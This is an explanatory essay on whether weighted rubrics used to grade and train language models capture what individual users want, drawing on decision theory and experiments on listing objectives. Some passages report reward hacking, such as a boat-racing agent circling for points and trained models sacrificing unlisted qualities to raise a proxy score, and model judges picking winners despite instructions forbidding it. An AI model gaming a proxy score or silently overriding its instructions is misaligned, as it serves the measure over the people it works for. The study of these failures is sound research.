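# Whether checklists of stated criteria can capture what an individual wants

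## How a rubric scores an answer and what it stands in for

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to grade the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each criterion names one thing that a good answer does or avoids, and most rubrics weight each criterion by its importance. The grader is usually another language model, which researchers call the judge. Developers use the scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them, so a rubric shapes how AI systems answer many people who had no part in writing it.

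*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), sorts grading schemes by how finely they divide the judgment of an answer. At one end, a judge gives a single verdict on the whole answer without a checklist. At the other end, every criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the judge decides whether the answer does something, not how well it does it.

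Experts such as physicians or lawyers often write rubrics, but their time is expensive, so models now write many of them, working from the task, a good sample answer, or two answers, one of which people preferred. Users can also write rubrics or help a model write them. Chen and colleagues mention ARCANE, a system that draws out people's preferences in conversation, turns them into criteria, and can update the criteria when the preferences change.

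### The arithmetic

The judge commonly takes one criterion at a time. In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, it receives the case, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason. The usual score then adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it like this, where *w* is the weight of criterion *j* and *c* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

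$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a user asks for a plan for a four-day city trip. The rubric has four items: the plan keeps to the budget (weight 3), includes the two museums the user named (2), puts the hotel near a station (2) and suggests a restaurant for each evening (1). Plan A keeps to the budget, includes the museums and has a hotel near a station, so it scores 7/8. Plan B keeps to the budget and suggests the restaurants, so it scores 4/8. The user picks plan B because it leaves the afternoons free, which is not one of the rubric's criteria.

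The obvious repair is to add an item for free afternoons. If only plan B meets it, plan B has 4 points plus the new item's weight against plan A's 7, so it scores higher only if free afternoons weigh more than 3, and therefore more than the budget. The user might well be reluctant to write down that free afternoons matter more than the budget, yet would still choose plan B.

Some rubrics also take points away. HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points and divides an answer's total by the sum of the positive points available. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who were testing their own company's medical assistant, give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A clinician asks about a hemophilia patient who keeps bleeding while the blood pressure falls. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician at the start to call for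 help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specific doses of clotting factor, and it subtracts 10 if the answer fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant's answer mentioned fluids but did nothing else on the list, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. HealthBench allows a negative score for a single conversation and clips only the average at zero, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Because the answer left out the call for help, it missed 10 points and lost another 10, so whoever wrote the rubric evidently thought the call mattered more than everything else together.

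### From tests to training

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, did much to make rubrics familiar. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), a model reads a health conversation and writes the best reply it can to the user's last message. By Chen and colleagues' count, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, nearly ten for each. Most of these criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade the medical summaries that Google shows with its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, physicians had written 85% for the particular conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid.

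Rubrics came into model training through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can set the reward by checking the answer. For most other tasks, developers have relied on a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer.

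In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI described Rubrics as Rewards, a method that uses rubric scores as the reward in training. Models wrote the rubrics, each with 7 to 20 items, using a reference answer that stood in for an expert. One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 2 for interpreting one of the blood values. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge scored them all.

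The researchers tried the weighted sum and also a looser scheme, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The looser scheme did better overall in their training runs. It still uses a rubric, but the judge decides how much each criterion counts, so grading by rubric and grading by overall judgment are less distinct than they first seem.

Rubrics have practical advantages for developers. A reward model returns only a number, and nobody can easily tell why one answer got 0.8 and another 0.3. With a rubric, as Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, people can read the grounds for a score and control which qualities earn reward. An auditor can go through it line by line. Rubrics are also easy to change. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that when a company revises its safety rules,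 it can edit the written criteria instead of collecting people's preferences again. Most importantly, rubrics can be used for tasks such as medical advice or long-form writing, where no program can check the answer. These tasks still can't be checked the way arithmetic can, because a model has to decide whether the answer meets each item. For this reason, *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of grading, describes rubric rewards as interpretable but "not deterministically verifiable".

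### What "wanting" can mean, and whose wants count

Whether 7/8 was the wrong score for plan A depends on what it means to want a plan. In the simplest sense, wanting a plan means choosing it, and the user chose plan B after seeing both. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) considers revealed preferences as a goal for AI systems and finds them inadequate, partly because people choose things that harm them and many different sets of aims can explain the same behavior. But choices are easy to collect, and reward models learn from them.

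What a person wants can also mean what they will be satisfied with later. The traveler may come home rested, or sorry to have missed the museums. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a decision, from "experienced utility", how good the outcome feels. Later ratings are an imperfect standard too, because people misremember how things felt. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people used chatbots for two weeks and rated 71 conversations both at the time and afterwards. Some changed their minds after running the code or trying out the ideas, though the sample is too small to show how common this is. One had cooked from an AI recipe, needed YouTube to get through the confusing parts and was disappointed by the meal.

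Another possible target is what a person would endorse on reflection, with the facts in hand and time to think. Gabriel discusses a similar idea, the preferences someone would have if rational and informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those deeper things and should not itself be the target. But nobody can directly observe what a person would endorse on reflection, which makes it easy to claim to know it on their behalf.

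These meanings can call for different rubrics. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering AI system, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A rubric with an item such as "disagrees where the user is mistaken" would give a lower score to the system most participants chose. Someone who judges what people want by what they choose would say the rubric had failed. A defender of written criteria can reply that the rubric was closer to what these people would endorse on reflection. The experiment cannot settle this because it recorded only people's choices and the reasons they gave.

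It also matters whose wants the list describes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read how 1,500 people from 75 countries described the way an AI system should behave. Of these people, 49% asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as sourced claims, expert opinion or a willingness to share unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, so people may have cared about values they didn't mention. Still, a rubric that fits the average user could fit few actual users well, and an item like "is truthful" can hide disagreement about what truthfulness means.

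HealthBench records what physicians think a good reply contains, but a frightened patient may want something else. Physicians also don't always write answers that meet such criteria. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases and other physicians grade the answers, which met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Most of the physicians in that pool were residents, still in specialist training, and people writing by hand tend to be brief. But a list of 30 items may also contain more than any one doctor would think to say.

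### Four ways a list can fail

The rubric in the travel example lacks a criterion for free afternoons. The user may have known that free afternoons mattered but not mentioned it. This is an unstated preference, and a good question could have brought it out. Or the user may have been unable to put the preference into words before seeing plan B. This is a tacit preference, and asking for a longer list would not have helped. The user may also have had no preference until comparing the two plans created one. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. All three leave the same gap in the rubric, so it takes experiments to tell them apart.

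A list can name everything that matters and still get the trade-offs wrong, meaning how much of one criterion the person would give up for more of another. A weighted sum fixes these trade-offs in advance. A plan that breaks the budget but meets the other three items scores 5/8 and beats plan B, which is the wrong result if the user has no more money. The weights often have little justification. Gunjal and colleagues assigned theirs by hand, 1.0 for an "essential" item and 0.7 for an "important" one. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, criticizes HealthBench because its physicians set weights without giving a transparent rationale. Zheng and colleagues weight all 30 of their criteria equally and admit that this ignores how severe different errors are. They also worry that an average rewards answers that meet only a few scattered criteria, so their main score gives no credit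 until an answer meets 10. This threshold implies different trade-offs from an average and can rank the same answers differently.

Judges can also get items wrong. Wolfe lists several known biases of model judges, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own output. People don't agree very well either. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians per case decided whether an answer met each criterion. Their agreement over 911 items was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. Two judges using the same rubric can therefore differ by more than half of plan A's 0.375 lead over plan B.

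Finally, a list that is adequate for grading can fail when a model is trained on it. Among plans written without the rubric in view, those with high scores may mostly be good plans. Training, however, searches for whatever scores highest. Rewarding a model on the four travel items encourages it to fit in both museums and a restaurant each evening, but gives it no credit for leaving an afternoon empty. The score has then become a proxy, a measurable quantity that the model optimizes in place of what the person wants. Gabriel warns that optimizing even an almost correct proxy could be disastrous, and describes an AI system that was trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game and circled endlessly for points without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Shan and Shao compare it to overfitting, because the model fits itself to one brittle version of the criteria. Some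 designers already correct for the more obvious ways to raise a score. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test, adjusts each score for the length of the response, presumably because a longer answer will meet more criteria even if the reader didn't want the extra material.

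## What theory says about incomplete lists of criteria

Decision analysts were adding up weighted criteria long before people used them to grade chatbots. They have used the method to compare houses, airport sites and, in one project for the US Air Force, 43 concepts for space and air systems on 134 attributes. They also worked out when the method is sound. The classic text is Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a foundation of multi-attribute utility theory, which deals with choices between options that differ in several respects. According to the theory, under a precise condition, a weighted sum ranks every option just as the person would, so splitting the judgment into parts loses nothing.

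### When a weighted sum is exact

The condition is mutual preferential independence. In plain words, how much of one thing a person would give up for another must not depend on how the option does on everything else. If a traveler would give up a museum for a better hotel on a rainy trip, the traveler must be willing to make the same swap on a sunny one. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the theorem for three or more attributes. A person's preferences fit the formula

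$$v(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_i \lambda_i\, v_i(x_i)$$

if and only if every group of attributes is independent of the rest in this way. Here *x* is how an option does on attribute *i*, the function *v* turns that into a score between 0 and 1, and *λ* is the attribute's weight. A rubric with yes-no items is the special case in which each score is either 0 or 1. (The theorem assumes attributes that vary by degree. With yes-no items, independence is still necessary, but it isn't always enough.)

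Pairs of criteria that break the condition are easy to find. A hotel near the station is an advantage in a plan that uses trains, but it may be a drawback in one that uses a rental car, because the area is noisy and has nowhere to park. No single weight for "hotel near a station" is right for both plans. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of buying a house. A buyer who pays a low price can use the extra space for parties, but one who pays a high price has no money left for parties and just has more to clean. The number of points for extra space should therefore depend on the price.

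A list can often absorb such interactions. The two travel criteria could become one, "the hotel's location suits the means of transport". Health economists multiply length of life by quality of life instead of adding them, because a life extension of zero years is worth nothing however good the health. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, derived a family of formulas from weaker independence conditions, with the plain sum as a special case. Criteria that interact can therefore still be stated, even though the interaction is a reason not to add up those particular items.

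Finding the right scores is harder than proving that they exist. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for consumption. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so an exact additive score exists. To find it, an analyst asks the person which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6, but on the exact additive score the halfway point is about 0.45. If the analyst adds up scores built from the natural answers, the total can rank lives wrongly, even though the list is complete, the preferences meet the condition and the person answered honestly.

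The theorem also assumes that the sum includes every attribute the person cares about, which practitioners know is a lot to assume. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British civil servants, has users check their list for completeness and warns that the important criteria may not be obvious at the start. A typical analysis has six to twenty criteria, though a decision such as where to store nuclear waste may need more than a hundred. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends the method as an aid to decision makers rather than a complete solution, because it "rarely captures all the nuances". The guide also notes that a good score on one criterion can offset a poor one on another. Where that would be wrong, an analyst can set a minimum for each criterion and drop any option that falls below it.

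### When the criteria leave the winner open

Even a complete list of criteria may not determine a winner until someone decides how much each criterion counts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a test. Someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A mentions both walking and the bus and says something about cost. Answer B recommends one option in at most 12 words. The rubric has an item for each of these four qualities, so each answer meets two. If the two items that A meets weigh 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights swapped, B wins by the same margin, and nothing in the rubric favors one set of weights over the other.

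The test starts from the set *W* of admissible weights, meaning all the weightings that the rubric's author has not ruled out. For each criterion *k*, let *x* be 1 if the criterion favors answer A, −1 if it favors B and 0 if the answers are level. The difference between the two scores then lies somewhere in the interval

$$\Big[\min_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k x_k\Big].$$

The rubric supports a verdict for A only if the whole interval lies above zero, meaning A wins under every admissible weighting, and a verdict for B only if the whole interval lies below zero. In the campus example, the interval runs at least from −0.4 to 0.4, so the result is "undetermined", which is different from a tie. The British manual makes the same distinction when it describes methods that can class two options as incomparable rather than equally good.

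The test doesn't require anyone to settle on exact weights. In the earlier example of the city trip, plan A had the museums and the well-placed hotel, plan B had the restaurants, and both kept to the budget. Plan A wins under any weighting in which the restaurants count for less than the museums and the hotel together. A user could probably be confident that they do, even if the weights of 2, 2 and 1 were guesses. Ruling out more weightings can add verdicts but never reverse one, and any added verdicts depend on the assumption used to rule out those weightings, not on the original list.

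Pan and colleagues applied their test to 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and also picked an overall winner. In 78% of the comparisons, one chatbot was rated better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so no weights were needed to choose between them. When people had picked an overall winner, they chose the other chatbot less than 1% of the time. Requiring each weight to lie between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 2.5% of comparisons, and in those the disagreement was 3.9%. These results support the case for lists, but the same people scored the criteria and picked the winner, so a general liking for one chatbot may have influenced all their answers.

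Model judges have trouble with the remaining cases. To study them, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as adding numbers or converting units. A program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs the criteria conflict. For the main test, the researchers showed the judge only which answer was ahead on each criterion, so it could not misread the answers themselves. They told it to declare every conflict undetermined and not to invent weights or go by the majority of criteria.

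Six open-weight models took the test without step-by-step reasoning. They made no mistakes on the pairs without a conflict. On the pairs with a conflict, they still picked a winner, in 9% of cases for the best model and 81% for the worst. Only 577 of these 2,233 picks stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and all 577 went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria. Counting criteria amounts to giving them equal weights, which is a defensible rule, but the instructions had banned it.

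Reasoning before answering nearly eliminated this failure. Three models that did so broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on a similar test. The researchers then gave GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model from OpenAI, the actual answers to read. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the instructions left the trade-offs unspecified, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it did not state what trade-off it had assumed. Better reasoning therefore helps a judge follow a rule about trade-offs, but it cannot supply the trade-offs a particular user would make.

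An explicit rule also doesn't help if the judge scores the criteria differently from the people whose preferences matter. On 23 pairs of chatbot answers where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations, despite having the explicit rule. In those 16, it had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which showed no conflict. When Pan and colleagues swapped raters' scores in MultiPref, another dataset of human comparisons, they found that other people's scores can mislead in the same way.

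The conflicts in TradeoffBench come from a generator, so its percentages don't measure how often deployed judges go wrong. The test also assumes that scores on the criteria can be added together, so a veto, such as refusing any plan that breaks the budget, needs a separate rule. Most importantly, a verdict can be fully supported by the rubric and still be wrong for the user. Plan A wins under every reasonable weighting of the four travel items, but the user prefers plan B for its free afternoons, which are not among those items.

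### What happens to the attributes left off the list

Training a model on a list gives it an incentive to sacrifice whatever the list leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their setup, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives an AI agent a score that depends on only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise that score as far as possible.

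They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles down, every attribute left out of the score ends at its lowest possible level. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can give up a little of it, put the freed resources into a listed attribute and get a higher score, so the process has not settled yet. This happens even if the agent has no hostility toward the omitted attributes, because they use resources that could raise the score elsewhere.

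Suppose the true value to a person is √a + √b, where a and b share a fixed budget of 10, and the list includes only a. At the start a is 2 and b is 8, so true value is 4.24. Raising a to 5 increases true value to 4.47, the highest possible, but the agent has no reason to stop there. When a reaches 8, true value is back at 4.24, and when a reaches 10 and b reaches 0, it is 3.16. True value rises and then falls because, with square roots, each further unit of a adds less than the one before, while each further unit taken from b reduces value by more.

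The loss in the example is limited because √b cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns losses without limit. It applies when pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or very bad, which diminishing returns and rising costs together tend to ensure. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete score eventually takes the person below any given level of value. With logarithms in place of the square roots, for instance, value would fall without limit as b approached zero. Choosing the listed attributes more wisely only delays this. In the paper's illustration, a recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the designers put in the score, total value ends up below where it started.

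The paper also proposes remedies, one of which is to make the agent keep every unlisted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In the example this would be safe but useless, since a cannot grow unless b shrinks. With several listed attributes, the agent could still improve the balance among them. The harder problem is telling an agent to leave alone the many things nobody has written down.

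The other remedy is to keep revising the list. At each stage the person lists the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, lets the agent work for a while, and then updates the list. If the agent doesn't waste resources, small enough steps are guaranteed to help. In the example, the person should start by listing a, because another unit of a is worth about twice as much as another unit of b. At 5 they are worth the same and the agent should stop. If the person combines both remedies and lists the most and the least valuable attributes at each stage, the process ends at the best possible outcome. This is a serious answer to the objection that lists are incomplete, because the person needs only a short list at any one time. But the person must be able to see what has changed and tell which attributes now matter most.

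### Pay, contracts and implied terms

Economists met the same problem in studying how to pay people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on a 1991 result by Holmström and Milgrom about workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Higher pay for the measured task draws effort away from the others, so employers can do better by rewarding it less than they could, or not at all. In the standard example, a bonus for test scores, which are easy to measure, encourages teachers to focus on test preparation at the expense of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may get better teaching.

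Adding an accurate criterion to a rubric for something the user really wants can make the trained model worse for that user, if the criterion pulls effort away from things the rubric can't measure. It may be better to give the criterion a low weight or leave it out. The analogy with teachers is imperfect, though, because a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches out of habit, pride or fondness for the students, while an AI model in training has only its earlier behavior to draw on. Weaker rewards therefore help only to the extent that the base model, the model before this training, already did the unmeasured things well.

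Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a broader argument from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would specify what should happen in every possible situation, but nobody writes one because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify every condition. Sometimes the parties also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. The same reasons apply to the reward used to train an AI system, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in specifying it "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also treats alignment as a case of one party acting on behalf of another.

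Yet incomplete contracts mostly work, because law and custom add implied terms that both sides roughly know. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't cover it either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability to consult norms outside their stated rewards.

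Defenders of checklists can therefore reasonably reply that a rubric need not list everything if the judge and the trained model can fill in what any sensible reader would assume. Today's models encode far more about ordinary expectations than a box-carrying robot does. Gunjal and colleagues' looser scheme, with one rating for the whole rubric, leaves some room for these unstated assumptions.

This is in some tension with Pan and colleagues, who count it as a fault when a judge fills a gap without saying so. Both can be right, because some gaps are easier to fill than others. Almost everyone wants the vase to survive, so a judge can safely add that term. But whether a traveler would rather have two museums or a free afternoon depends on the traveler. Implied terms come from what a community generally expects, so they help least when a person's wishes are unusual.

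### When an incomplete list does well

The theorem on omitted attributes depends on its assumptions, and some of them fail in ways that favor lists. The most important of these is that all attributes compete for the same resources. Suppose that in the example b stays at 8 whatever happens to a. Raising a from 2 to 10 then lifts value from 4.24 to 5.99, and the list that includes only a leads to the best possible result. Some qualities of a chatbot's answer are probably like this. For example, getting a sum right need not make the answer less polite. Other qualities clearly compete, because the length of an answer, a reader's patience and the number of afternoons in a four-day trip are all limited.

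The theorem also assumes that more of a listed attribute always raises the score, but once an answer meets a yes-no item, more of the attribute adds nothing. If the item in the example were "a is at least 5", the agent could stop at 5, where value is highest. This advantage of checklists over open-ended scores depends on where the author sets the threshold. With "a is at least 9", the agent has to move to a point where value is 4.00, lower than at the start. A long rubric can also have so many items that meeting them all uses up the whole budget.

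Another solution is mild optimization. In the example, the person gains as long as the agent stops before *a* reaches 8. Using a rubric to choose between two finished answers is mild in this sense, while training can optimize much further. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several earlier works that propose limiting optimization as a remedy for flawed objectives, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

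How much optimization is safe depends on the starting point. Starting from a = 2, a can increase a long way before the person is worse off, but from a = 5, where the balance is already right, any increase does harm. Training on an incomplete list may therefore do more harm to a model that already serves a user well than to one that serves them poorly. The score rises steadily between a = 2 and a = 10, even though true value starts to fall at a = 5, so whoever decides when to stop needs other evidence of what the person wants.

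## Experiments that ask people to list what they want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes what happens to the things a person leaves off a list, but not how much people leave off. Ralph Keeney, whose early work had helped to justify weighted sums, later helped measure this. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), business students listed everything that mattered to them in an important decision, then looked through a longer list that the researchers had prepared. About half of the items the students recognized as relevant were missing from their own lists.

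### What people leave off

In the first study, 62 MBA students imagined choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. They wrote down every objective they thought relevant, on a page with 19 blank lines. (An objective, such as keeping costs down, plays the same part in a decision as a criterion in a rubric.) They then went through a master list of 28 objectives and ticked those that applied to them. Next they matched their own entries to the ticked items, so that a difference in wording would not count as an omission. One broad entry could cover several items. Finally, they ranked their ten most important objectives.

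On average, the students wrote 7.4 objectives and ticked 13.6. Only 6.0 of the ticked items matched anything they had written, so they recognized 7.6 that they had not listed. They did better with the objectives they cared about most, writing down an average of 3.6 of their top five, and 90% wrote down the one they ranked first. Still, 71% missed at least one of their top five. If rubrics are similar, a user who writes one in a single sitting will probably include their main concern and miss something they consider almost as important.

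If the students just stopped writing too soon, those with the shortest lists should have recognized the most new items. Bond and colleagues found that students with longer lists recognized slightly more, though the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero. This doesn't fully rule out low effort, because a student with many concerns will tend both to write more and to tick more.

Students who had just seen which items they forgot might also have ranked their own entries higher to look competent. In the second study, 70 executive MBA students therefore only circled their top ten. About a week later, when they were less likely to remember which items they had written themselves, they received those ten by email to rank. Of these students, 35% had missed their most important objective, and the missed items in the top ten had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for the students' own.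 The delay may not explain the whole rise from 10% to 35%, since these students came from a different program and had written shorter lists.

The third study gave people more time. Its 28 students, who were choosing a summer internship, had a week to think about their objectives, got a reminder partway through, and could consult other people. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. When they rated importance from 1 to 9 several days afterwards, the missed objectives averaged 6.8 and the listed ones 7.4.

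Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, a new company that the disk-drive maker Seagate had assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. He began working with it in 1995. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it described what the company wanted. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half, although they were experienced and had time, help and a reason to be thorough. However, they were describing a company's aims, which different executives might well see differently, and approving a joint list in a meeting is easier than ticking each item individually.

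### Whether a tick is a preference

A student who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" on a checklist may well tick it without ever having cared about it when choosing an internship. Bond and colleagues checked for this in two ways in their third study. They added a bogus objective to the final ratings, mentoring other employees, which no student had mentioned and which was not on the master list. It received an average rating of 2.9. They also included a baseline objective, improving communication skills, which only five students had ticked. It averaged 4.7, about two points below the missed objectives. The students were therefore not rating everything highly, and they still thought the missed objectives mattered several days after ticking them.

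The checks don't show that students cared about the ticked items before they read them. Most students had already passed over the baseline item, so its low rating shows only that they were consistent about what they had and hadn't ticked. Some items were probably unstated preferences that the list brought back to mind, but others may have been constructed preferences, which the list itself created. A week's delay doesn't separate the two, because a preference formed while reading the list can last a week.

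The size of the gap also depends on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The internship list had separate items for enhancing a resume, improving one's attractiveness for full-time offers and working at a respected company. A student with one idea in mind could tick all three and match only one, which would overstate the gap. Bond and colleagues suspect that the larger error understates it, because students were generous in matching. One student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts. Because errors are possible in both directions, "about half" is a rough figure.

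The studies also don't show that anyone chose badly because they left out criteria, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge. A missing criterion changes a choice only if the options differ on it and the other criteria don't already favor the same option. Someone who forgets to list electives loses nothing if every school offers plenty of them. This reasoning applies to choosing between existing options, not to training a model on the list.

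### How to get a longer list

Two years later, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people miss objectives and how to help them list more. They first had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them 36 possible ones, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said that they had thought too narrowly and 36% that they had not thought hard enough. Only 6% said they could not put their objectives into words. These answers suggest that people could state most of the criteria they leave out, which would favor checklists. However, people may not explain their own mental lapses well, and the students were shown only objectives that the researchers had been able to put into words.

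The researchers also sorted the objectives from earlier data into four categories and found that each student's list was concentrated in a few of them. In one study, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest, compared with 1.84 and 1.36 for an even spread. Part of that difference would arise by chance, because the researchers ranked the categories by the number of objectives each student listed, but it fits what the students said about thinking too narrowly.

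Researchers therefore tried giving people category headings, which made their lists more detailed but no more complete. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 objectives without help, then added 4.5 more after seeing a page of headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". They rated the additions almost as important as the originals, at 7.3 against 7.7. Since a second chance alone might have produced the additions, the next study gave some of its 158 MBA students headings from the start. These students listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for students without headings, but both groups later recognized an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed.

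Students who saw four sample objectives before they began writing did worse, missing an average of 10.8 objectives. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Three of the four examples concerned reputation or ranking, and a more varied set might have done less harm.

The most effective remedy was to tell people their list was incomplete. In the last study, 295 students wrote down an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. When the researchers only asked them to check for anything missing, 20% added something, and the average addition was 0.55 objectives. Other students read that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives at first and can find more with some thought. Of these students, 88% added something, and the average addition was 2.77. Asking for at least nine more raised the average to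 4.87. On average, the students rated their additions as important as their original entries. This is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because students who received the warning had also read that forgotten objectives are just as important as remembered ones. The dissertation study had a similar result without such a warning, but with far fewer people.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people first write a list alone, then try to double it, and only then consult a ready-made one. A developer who asks a user to approve a model-drafted rubric reverses this order. The draft may remind the user of things they would have forgotten, as the master lists did, but it may also keep them from thinking of anything else. Asking for the user's own criteria first would avoid this with little extra effort.

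### Whether people know their reasons

A list can also contain things that play no part in the person's choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their judgments largely by working out which reasons would be plausible. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the 1977 paper perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies, but found no experimental program continuing its work.

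In the best-known experiment in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passersby in a shop judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly about position, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought features such as the knit or the weave seemed to people like better reasons for liking stockings.

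This experiment is weaker evidence against checklists than it first appears. The stockings' position at the right-hand end of the table influenced shoppers' choices, but most shoppers would surely have called it a mistake to count position, so a checklist that left it out would describe what they wanted better than their choices did. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects to the usual reading of the experiment, arguing that people who cite it against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about. Nisbett and Wilson themselves conceded that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

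Another of their experiments, which Nisbett ran with Bellows, bears more directly on stated criteria. Participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants judged her and then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Their reports were very accurate for judgments of her intelligence, correlating at 0.94 with the details' real effects. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her and close to zero for judgments of her sympathy and flexibility.

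Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments. Their guesses closely matched the participants' reports on all four judgments, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on the same common beliefs about what influences people. If that were true in general, a user's own rubric would be little better than one a stranger wrote for them.

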